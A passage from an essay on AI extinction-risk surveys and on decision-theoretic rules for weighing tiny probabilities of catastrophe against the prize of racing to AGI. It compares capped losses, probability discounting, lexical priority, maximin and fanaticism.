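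AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median rose to 10 percent. When the researchers combined three versions of the question, 26 percent of respondents gave at least a 25 percent chance. Only about 10 percent of the people invited replied, and the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less.

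Other surveys cover smaller catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. It has separate questions for slow AI progress and for AI that matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

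| Survey | Outcome | Period | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | More than 10% of people die | By 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | By 2100 | 10% |
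| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, more than a million deaths | 2025–2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly changed version of the AI Impacts question to a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models. These models learned from human writing, so their agreement with the researchers is not independent evidence.

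In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that 10 percent within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Yudkowsky expects everyone to die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

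Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* doubt that these numbers deserve so much attention, arguing that a focus on speculative futures distracts from present harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers found little concern about existential threats. But that survey asked what worried them, and a researcher who worries more about other things can still put the chance of extinction at 5 percent. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts responds to doubts about its method by noting that four differently worded questions produced similar medians in 2023, 10 percent for one and 5 percent for the others.

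The researchers gave similar answers to different questions, so their opinions seem fairly stable, but they may not be accurate. Even if an estimate is ten times too high, the remaining risk is still half a percent or more, and people routinely insure their homes against less likely disasters.

### One competitor's share of the risk

Survey respondents estimate the total risk, but a competitor's decision depends on Δp, the risk that its own racing adds. This added risk was zero in Tan's basic game and 18 percentage points for one of Gan's labs.

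The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 is 8 percentage points higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. As a rough illustration, if speed causes that difference and one lab's decision accounts for a hundredth of it, the lab adds about one in 1,250 to the risk. An engineer with a thousandth of the lab's influence would add about one in 1.25 million. These shares are invented, and the catastrophe need not be extinction, but probabilities of this size are far larger than those in Pascal's mugging.

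A lab's restraint can matter even if it will probably achieve nothing. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the lab's withdrawal would lead its rivals to stop as well, which would remove a 10 percent risk of extinction. The lab's Δp is then 0.1 percent. With the earlier figures of $80 quadrillion for the loss of everyone alive (D) and $1 trillion for the prize (V), D is 80,000 times V, so the expected loss from racing is 80 times the prize. This result doesn't depend on counting an astronomical number of future lives, but it does depend on the lab counting the deaths of everyone alive.

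The journalist Dylan Matthews made the best-known accusation of Pascalian reasoning in 2015, after a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. According to *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, people there told him that work to reduce AI risk would be enormously valuable however small its chance of success. Matthews replied that the argument depends on whether a donation has a 10⁻¹⁵ or a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of saving humanity, and that nobody could tell which.

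The response argues that uncertainty about AI is no reason to choose probabilities this small. It also quotes Rob Wiblin, who estimated that a volunteer in a US presidential campaign has between a one in 10 million and a one in 100,000 chance of changing the result, yet nobody dismisses campaigning as a Pascal's mugging. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* makes the same comparison with voting. The illustrative engineer's effect falls within Wiblin's range.

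A commenter who had heard the same arguments at the conference defended Matthews. He took Matthews to mean that the evidence did not favour a useful probability over a uselessly small one. Another commenter accepted that AI might be dangerous but asked for evidence that anyone could change the outcome. The surveys have since made it harder to call the danger far-fetched, but they provide almost no evidence of how much a donor, an engineer or a company can do about it.

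The comparison with elections shows that a small probability alone is no reason to ignore a large stake. But analysts can use past elections to estimate how often a few votes decide the result, and an extra vote for a candidate never reduces that candidate's total. A company that joins the AGI race to make it safer has no such record, and joining may make extinction more likely.

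## Can survival be given great weight without letting tiny probabilities rule?

A laboratory may want to refuse any serious risk of extinction without letting very remote possibilities determine its decisions. Suppose it would gain 1 unit of prize by racing and counts extinction as a loss of a trillion units. If racing raises the total risk of extinction by one in a thousand, the expected loss is a billion units. If racing raises it by only one in a billion, the expected loss is still 1,000 units, so an expected-utility maximiser would not race in either case. Many people would agree about the one-in-a-thousand risk but think it absurd to give up the prize over a one-in-a-billion risk.

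Several rules try to separate the two cases:

| Rule | Racing adds one in a thousand | Racing adds one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected utility, with a loss of a trillion units | Hold back | Hold back |
| Cap the loss at 10,000 units | Hold back | Race |
| Ignore added risks below one in a million | Hold back | Race |
| Put survival first, but only if the added risk is above one in a million | Hold back | Race |
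| Avoid the worst possible outcome, when holding back guarantees survival | Hold back | Hold back |
| Avoid the worst possible outcome, when extinction is possible anyway | No advice | No advice |

### Why every rule has a cost

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability about 0.1 percent lower, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

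Someone who approves of the final ticket is reckless, Beckstead and Thomas's word for fanatical. Someone who refuses one of the trades is timid, because they think no increase in the payoff could make up for that trade's tiny drop in probability. The only other response is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. That rejects transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

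The argument also works for losses. A 99.9 percent chance of losing 10 units is worse than the certain loss of the laboratory's 1-unit prize, and a 99.8 percent chance of losing 100 is worse still. After about 20,700 steps, the probability has fallen to one in a billion. If every step makes things worse and the ranking is transitive, there is a finite loss so bad that the laboratory should give up its prize to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of it. To escape this conclusion, the laboratory must find a step where a loss ten times as large, and only 0.1 percent less likely, is no worse.

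Giving up transitivity could leave a laboratory in a race with no best speed to choose. It might prefer each slight acceleration to its present speed, yet prefer the speed it started at to the one it ends up at. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this option, although they think their argument could reasonably make someone more sympathetic to it.

### Capping the loss

Bounded disutility keeps expected-utility reasoning but limits how bad any outcome can be. With a cap of 10,000 units, the one-in-a-thousand risk carries an expected loss of 10 units, so the laboratory holds back. The one-in-a-billion risk carries an expected loss of a hundred-thousandth of a unit, so the laboratory races. The expected loss equals the gain from racing when the added risk is one in 10,000.

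In a contest model, a capped loss works like any other finite D. If two rivals compete for a prize of 1 unit in the Tullock contest described earlier, the probability of extinction is about one in 20,000. The cap also has a basis in expected utility theory, because the standard axioms typically require utilities to be bounded, as Kosonen notes in *Expected Value Fanaticism*.

The difficulties appear as losses approach the cap. As an illustration, suppose a government sets the loss from N lost lives at 10,000 × N/(N + 1 billion):

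| Lives lost | Loss in units |
|---|---|
| 800 million, a tenth of humanity | 4,444 |
| 8 billion, everyone alive | 8,889 |
| 10 quadrillion, including future generations | 9,999.999 |

Losing more than a million times the present population counts as only an eighth worse than losing the present population. The government would also rather take an 11 percent chance of killing everyone alive than let a tenth of humanity die for certain, because 11 percent of 8,889, the loss if everyone dies, is much less than 4,444, the loss if a tenth die. Yet if nobody knows who would be in that tenth, the gamble increases each person's risk of death from 10 to 11 percent. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, proves more generally that anyone who adds up people's welfare and then caps the total will sometimes choose an option that is better for no one and worse for some.

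A cap therefore encourages gambling with very large losses, which Beckstead and Thomas consider especially implausible. It also makes the importance of survival depend on how bad things already are. A government that has fallen 9,999 units below its baseline has only 1 unit left to lose, so it would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction for a prize that justified a risk of only one in 10,000 at the baseline. If the total includes past suffering, the government would need to know how people fared in distant centuries before deciding whether to race. It could avoid this by counting only the losses its own choice causes, though philosophers have criticised that approach too.

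Raising the cap far above any realistic loss would remove most of these distortions. But with a cap of 10 billion units, the one-in-a-billion risk carries an expected loss of 10 units, and the laboratory must again give up its prize.

### Ignoring very small risks

Another approach leaves the loss uncapped and ignores sufficiently small probabilities. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it. Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. If the threshold is one in a million, the laboratory counts the one-in-a-thousand risk in full and holds back, but treats the one-in-a-billion risk as zero and races.

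This works only if the laboratory applies the threshold to Δp, the risk that its own racing adds. Suppose the total risk of extinction is 10 percent if it holds back and 10.0000001 percent if it races. Extinction is likely enough in both cases that a rule for ignoring improbable outcomes would not exclude it, and the added risk would still count as an expected loss of 1,000 units.

Kosonen examines a rule that does apply to a person's own contribution. It separates cases in which a catastrophe happens whatever the person does, cases in which it never happens, and cases in which the person's choice makes the difference. A person following the rule ignores the chance of making a difference if it is small enough. In Kosonen's example, a donor called Shivani can save about two lives by giving $10,000 to a malaria charity, or lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 10 billion. If Shivani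 ignores the one in 10 billion chance, she should choose the malaria charity.

Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 separate decisions, such as whether to start a training run or skip a safety test, and each independently adds 0.9 in a million to the risk of extinction. Every decision falls below the one-in-a-million threshold, so the laboratory treats its risk as zero, but together they create a risk of about 0.9 percent. If five laboratories do the same, the risk reaches about 4.4 percent. Making extinction a thousand times worse would not slow any of them down, because each multiplies the loss by zero. A laboratory can also keep a larger risk from being counted by splitting one decision into several that each fall below the threshold.

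### Counting choices together

Smith and Monton address this problem for a single person by judging similar choices together. If their total risk is above the threshold, the person must not ignore any of it. Kosonen considers doing the same for choices made by different people. In one of her examples, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Each system has a tiny chance of success, but if enough are used, one will probably succeed. If every operator ignores that tiny chance to save the small trouble of trying, the asteroid will almost certainly hit.

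She proposes that each operator ask whether the group has a real chance of making a difference. By that standard, the five laboratories must consider their 50,000 decisions together. Their combined risk of 4.4 percent is far above the threshold, so none of them may ignore its share.

Counting choices together doesn't necessarily bring back Pascal's mugging. Kosonen points out that even if a vast number of people met the same mugger, the chance that any of them would benefit would still be tiny, because they would all depend on whether he has magic powers. The laboratories' risks might be related in the same way. If all 50,000 decisions would be fatal only under one far-fetched theory about AI, and that theory has a 0.9 in a million chance of being true, then the total risk is also 0.9 in a million. The total reaches 4.4 percent only if each decision could go wrong independently.

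It is much less clear which choices belong in the group. A laboratory that counts only this week's decisions could ignore nearly all of them, but it could ignore almost none if it counted every company's decisions over a century. It is also unclear why someone who cares only about consequences should consider a group's probability of making a difference when their own choice barely affects it.

### What else goes wrong at the threshold

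Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that a person who ignores improbable outcomes becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. A laboratory that ignores a risk of 0.9 in a million would pay nothing to reduce it to 0.9 in a billion. Beckstead and Thomas discuss a version of this approach that uses the ignored outcomes to break ties. The laboratory would then take a free precaution, but not one that cost a dollar.

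Under that version, the threshold would also make a laboratory prefer a 0.9999999 in a million chance of extinction to a 1.0000001 in a million chance of losing a dollar. A vague threshold might make the cutoff less abrupt, but it would also make the laboratory's behavior harder for rivals to predict.

Some versions can even favour an option that is plainly worse. Kosonen illustrates this with two space programmes and an artificially high threshold of just over 2 percent. Programme A gives humanity a 3 percent chance of surviving for 2 billion years and a 2 percent chance of surviving for 5 billion. Programme B is the same, except that in half of the cases where A would achieve 5 billion years, B achieves only 2 billion. The rule compares each programme with doing nothing and ignores the chance of 5 billion years, which is below the threshold in both cases. That leaves A with a 3 percent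 chance of 2 billion years and B with a 4 percent chance, so B gets the higher score, although it never does better than A and sometimes does worse.

Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues that people who ignore small probabilities can lose money through a series of trades that each look attractive. For example, suppose racing would gain a laboratory 1 unit but add two in a million to the risk of extinction. The laboratory refuses because the added risk is above its threshold for ignoring risks. But it would pay 0.1 units for a lottery with a 40 percent chance of committing it to race, because the lottery adds a risk of only 0.8 in a million, which is below the threshold. If the lottery commits it to race, the added risk is two in a million again, and the laboratory pays another 0.1 units to cancel. Either way, it doesn't race and has lost money.

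A laboratory that foresaw this could refuse the lottery or bind itself to follow through. Kosonen examines several such solutions and concludes that the problem still makes the approach less plausible. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* raises a different problem for lotteries in which every outcome is improbable. Someone who ignores small probabilities cannot ignore all the outcomes, so they need a procedure for deciding which ones count. The paper argues that any such procedure leads to either fanatical choices or circular preferences.

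A related proposal is to ignore only outcomes we know will not happen. Wilkinson considers using it to dismiss strange gambles over humanity's future. A laboratory might claim to know that one routine training run won't kill everyone, and it might say the same about each of 50,000 decisions. But it could hardly claim to know that none of those decisions will kill everyone if their combined risk is 4.4 percent.

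### Putting survival first above a threshold

A threshold can instead limit how much extinction risk a laboratory may accept for the prize. Survival has lexical priority whenever two options differ in extinction risk by more than one in a million. Otherwise, the laboratory chooses between them based on the prize. Compton's reported limit of three in a million is a threshold of this sort.

With a prize of 1 unit, the rule leads to the same choice as ignoring small risks, but the two differ when the prize is enormous. Suppose racing would gain 10 billion units and carry a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction. A laboratory that ignores small risks but otherwise weighs expected gains and losses would race, since the expected loss is only 1 billion units. A laboratory that puts survival first whenever the risk is above the threshold would not accept that risk for a prize of any size.

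Like pure lexical priority, the rule can require a laboratory to race no matter what it sacrifices, but only if the laboratory believes that racing would lower the total risk by more than one in a million. When the difference in risk is small, laboratories choose according to the prize, so those in the splitting example would make all 50,000 decisions and create the same 4.4 percent risk.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this splitting problem in 2006 against moral theories with absolute prohibitions. They imagined a skier about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. Under such a theory, shooting the skier is permissible if he means to kill them but absolutely wrong if he is innocent. Suppose the theory permits shooting when the chance of innocence is below 5 percent. If two such skiers each have a 4 percent chance of being innocent, it permits shooting each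 one. But shooting both carries a nearly 8 percent chance of killing at least one innocent person, so the theory forbids it. Michael Huemer argued in 2010 that if theories with lexical priorities avoid this kind of paradox, they risk becoming either irrelevant to real decisions or absurdly demanding.

Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach replied in 2019 that absolutists can handle risk with ordinary expected utility theory. One way to apply this idea to a race is to cap the prize instead of the loss. Suppose no prize can be worth more than 100 units and extinction is a loss of 100 million. No prize can then justify an added risk above one in a million, but the laboratory will still accept the one-in-a-billion risk for 1 unit, because the expected loss is only 0.1 units.

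Splitting a decision into small risks no longer makes the laboratory willing to take them. A risk of 0.9 in a million carries an expected loss of 90 units, so the laboratory will not take it for a prize of 1. Taking 10,000 such risks would carry an expected loss of about 900,000 units and could never gain more than 100. The disadvantage is that the laboratory will risk very little for better outcomes, because once the prize is close to 100, even a cure for every disease would add almost nothing.

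### Avoiding the worst case

The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody can estimate them. If holding back guarantees survival, maximin forbids racing when it carries any risk of extinction, even one in a billion.

In a real race, a rival's AGI may cause extinction even if a laboratory holds back. The worst outcome is then extinction whether the laboratory races or not, so maximin doesn't favor either option. As with infinite disutility, a small risk counts the same as a large one. Maximin is therefore useful to a government that can stop every competitor, provided nothing else threatens humanity, but it gives a competitor no reason to stop first.

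The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more limited precautionary principle in 2006. Under it, decision-makers use maximin only when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. They also consider only realistic threats, which excludes far-fetched stories about routine actions.

These conditions may suit a treaty between all the competitors, if each is content to live without AGI. They fit a single competitor badly, because it usually wants the prize very much and can't guarantee an acceptable minimum while its rivals are racing.

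The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong precautionary principles, like a ban on every positive risk of extinction, are flawed because no option satisfies them. He has supported a narrower principle for catastrophes that takes account of the costs and dangers of precautions. In a race, this would mean comparing how likely extinction is under each option, which maximin does not do.

### Accepting tiny probabilities

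A laboratory could also accept that it should give up its prize to avoid the one-in-a-billion risk. It would then face the problems described earlier, including extortion and decisions that depend on differences in risk that nobody can measure.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting this view is worse than accepting it. Anyone who rejects it must turn down attractive trade-offs. They must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their choices will sometimes depend on events they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt.

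A small example, adapted from Kosonen's account of a related argument, shows how unaffected events come in. One option saves one life for certain. A long shot has a 10 percent chance of saving 11 lives and otherwise saves nobody. On a distant planet that we cannot affect, there is a 10 percent chance that nobody will survive and a 9 percent chance of each number of survivors from 1 to 10. The long shot happens to succeed in exactly the cases where nobody survives on the distant planet. Adding up the lives in both places gives these probabilities:

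| Total lives | Saving one for certain | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The long shot is at least as likely to reach any given total, and more likely to reach any total above 1, so it seems better overall. If events on the distant planet should not affect our choice, the long shot must also be better here. We can repeat the argument with a much smaller probability and a larger number of lives. The version for losses implies that a tiny risk of a large enough catastrophe is worse than a small certain loss.

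The argument assumes that better odds at every level make a gamble better, and that distant gambles we cannot affect are irrelevant. Kosonen reports a proof by the philosopher Jeffrey Russell that these two assumptions contradict each other if gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. This gives critics a reason to doubt the argument, although the example above has only finitely many outcomes. In 2024 Wilkinson replied with a narrower version of the second assumption, which treats distant gambles as irrelevant only if they are statistically independent of ours. This version avoids the contradiction and still leads to fanaticism.

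Beckstead and Thomas identify another problem with fanaticism. If a large enough finite loss makes a one-in-a-billion risk unacceptable, an infinite loss must do so too, and the same holds for any other probability. A fanatical laboratory that thinks infinite losses are possible would therefore have to put avoiding them above everything else. The problems of infinite disutility would then return, even though the laboratory treated extinction as a finite loss.

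Even someone who thinks fanaticism is probably wrong may find it hard to avoid. Suppose a laboratory is 99 percent confident that the loss from extinction is at most 10,000 units, but leaves a 1 percent chance that it is a trillion. If it averages the two, weighted by its confidence in each, the loss from extinction is about 10 billion units, and the one-in-a-billion risk carries an expected loss of 10. The laboratory then holds back because of a theory it thinks is almost certainly false. Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general version of this result but also describe ways to avoid it, such as following only the theory one finds most plausible.

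Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* defends expected value on the grounds that gains and losses tend to average out over a long series of decisions. This argument is strong for ordinary risks but applies poorly to extinction, which ends the series. Kosonen also notes that maximising expected utility is, in some cases with tiny probabilities and vast payoffs, overwhelmingly likely to turn out worse even in the long run.

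### Limiting the theory to ordinary stakes

Some philosophers would rather limit the use of decision theory than choose among these drawbacks. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares theories of choice that fail at extreme probabilities and values to a theory of physics that fails at extreme speeds. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post inspired by Beckstead and Thomas's paper, argues that people can reasonably set formal decision theory aside when huge values make it give bad results. That may be sensible for one person who meets a mugger, but in a race each competitor also has to predict what its rivals will do, and it can't do so if they abandon their usual reasoning at some unknown point.

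A proposal by the philosopher Christian Tarsney offers more guidance. It requires us to choose one option over another only if the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. As Kosonen explains, uncertainty about the rest of the world can make the option with the higher expected utility meet this standard. This happens less easily when the expected utility comes from a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. The proposal might therefore require a laboratory to refuse a substantial risk of extinction but let it choose whether to take a remote one. The boundary between substantial and remote risks would depend on how much uncertainty there already was, and tiny probabilities would sometimes still determine what the laboratory must do.

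### When racing adds a percentage point

These rules disagree most about risks far smaller than those in several of the race models, such as Gan's. If racing adds even one percentage point, every rule that gives any advice tells the laboratory to hold back for a prize of 1 unit. The rules still disagree about how large a prize would justify the risk:

| Rule | Prize needed to justify an added risk of 1 percent |
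|---|---|
| Maximise expected utility, with a loss of a trillion units | 10 billion units |
| Cap the loss at 10,000 units | 100 units |
| Ignore added risks below one in a million | 10 billion units |
| Put survival first above one in a million | No prize is enough |
| Avoid the worst possible outcome, when holding back guarantees survival | No prize is enough |

At this level, whose losses the laboratory counts usually matters more than which decision rule it follows. A laboratory that would lose only a third of its prize in a catastrophe would race whether it capped its losses, ignored small risks or maximised expected utility. If it counted the deaths of everyone alive, it would hold back under all three rules.

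Suppose a laboratory thinks that its racing would lower the total risk by one percentage point. It still has a large saviour premium whether the loss is set at a trillion units or capped at 10,000, and lexical priority above the threshold requires it to compete.

The choice of rule matters again when people inside a company decide separately. An engineer who skips one test may add less than one in a million to the risk, and so may a manager who approves one training run. If everyone follows a rule that ignores such risks, many of these decisions can together add a full percentage point without anyone breaking the rule. With a capped loss or an ordinary finite one, the company can assign each decision its share of the expected loss. With a negligibility threshold, someone has to add up the risks before people make their separate decisions.
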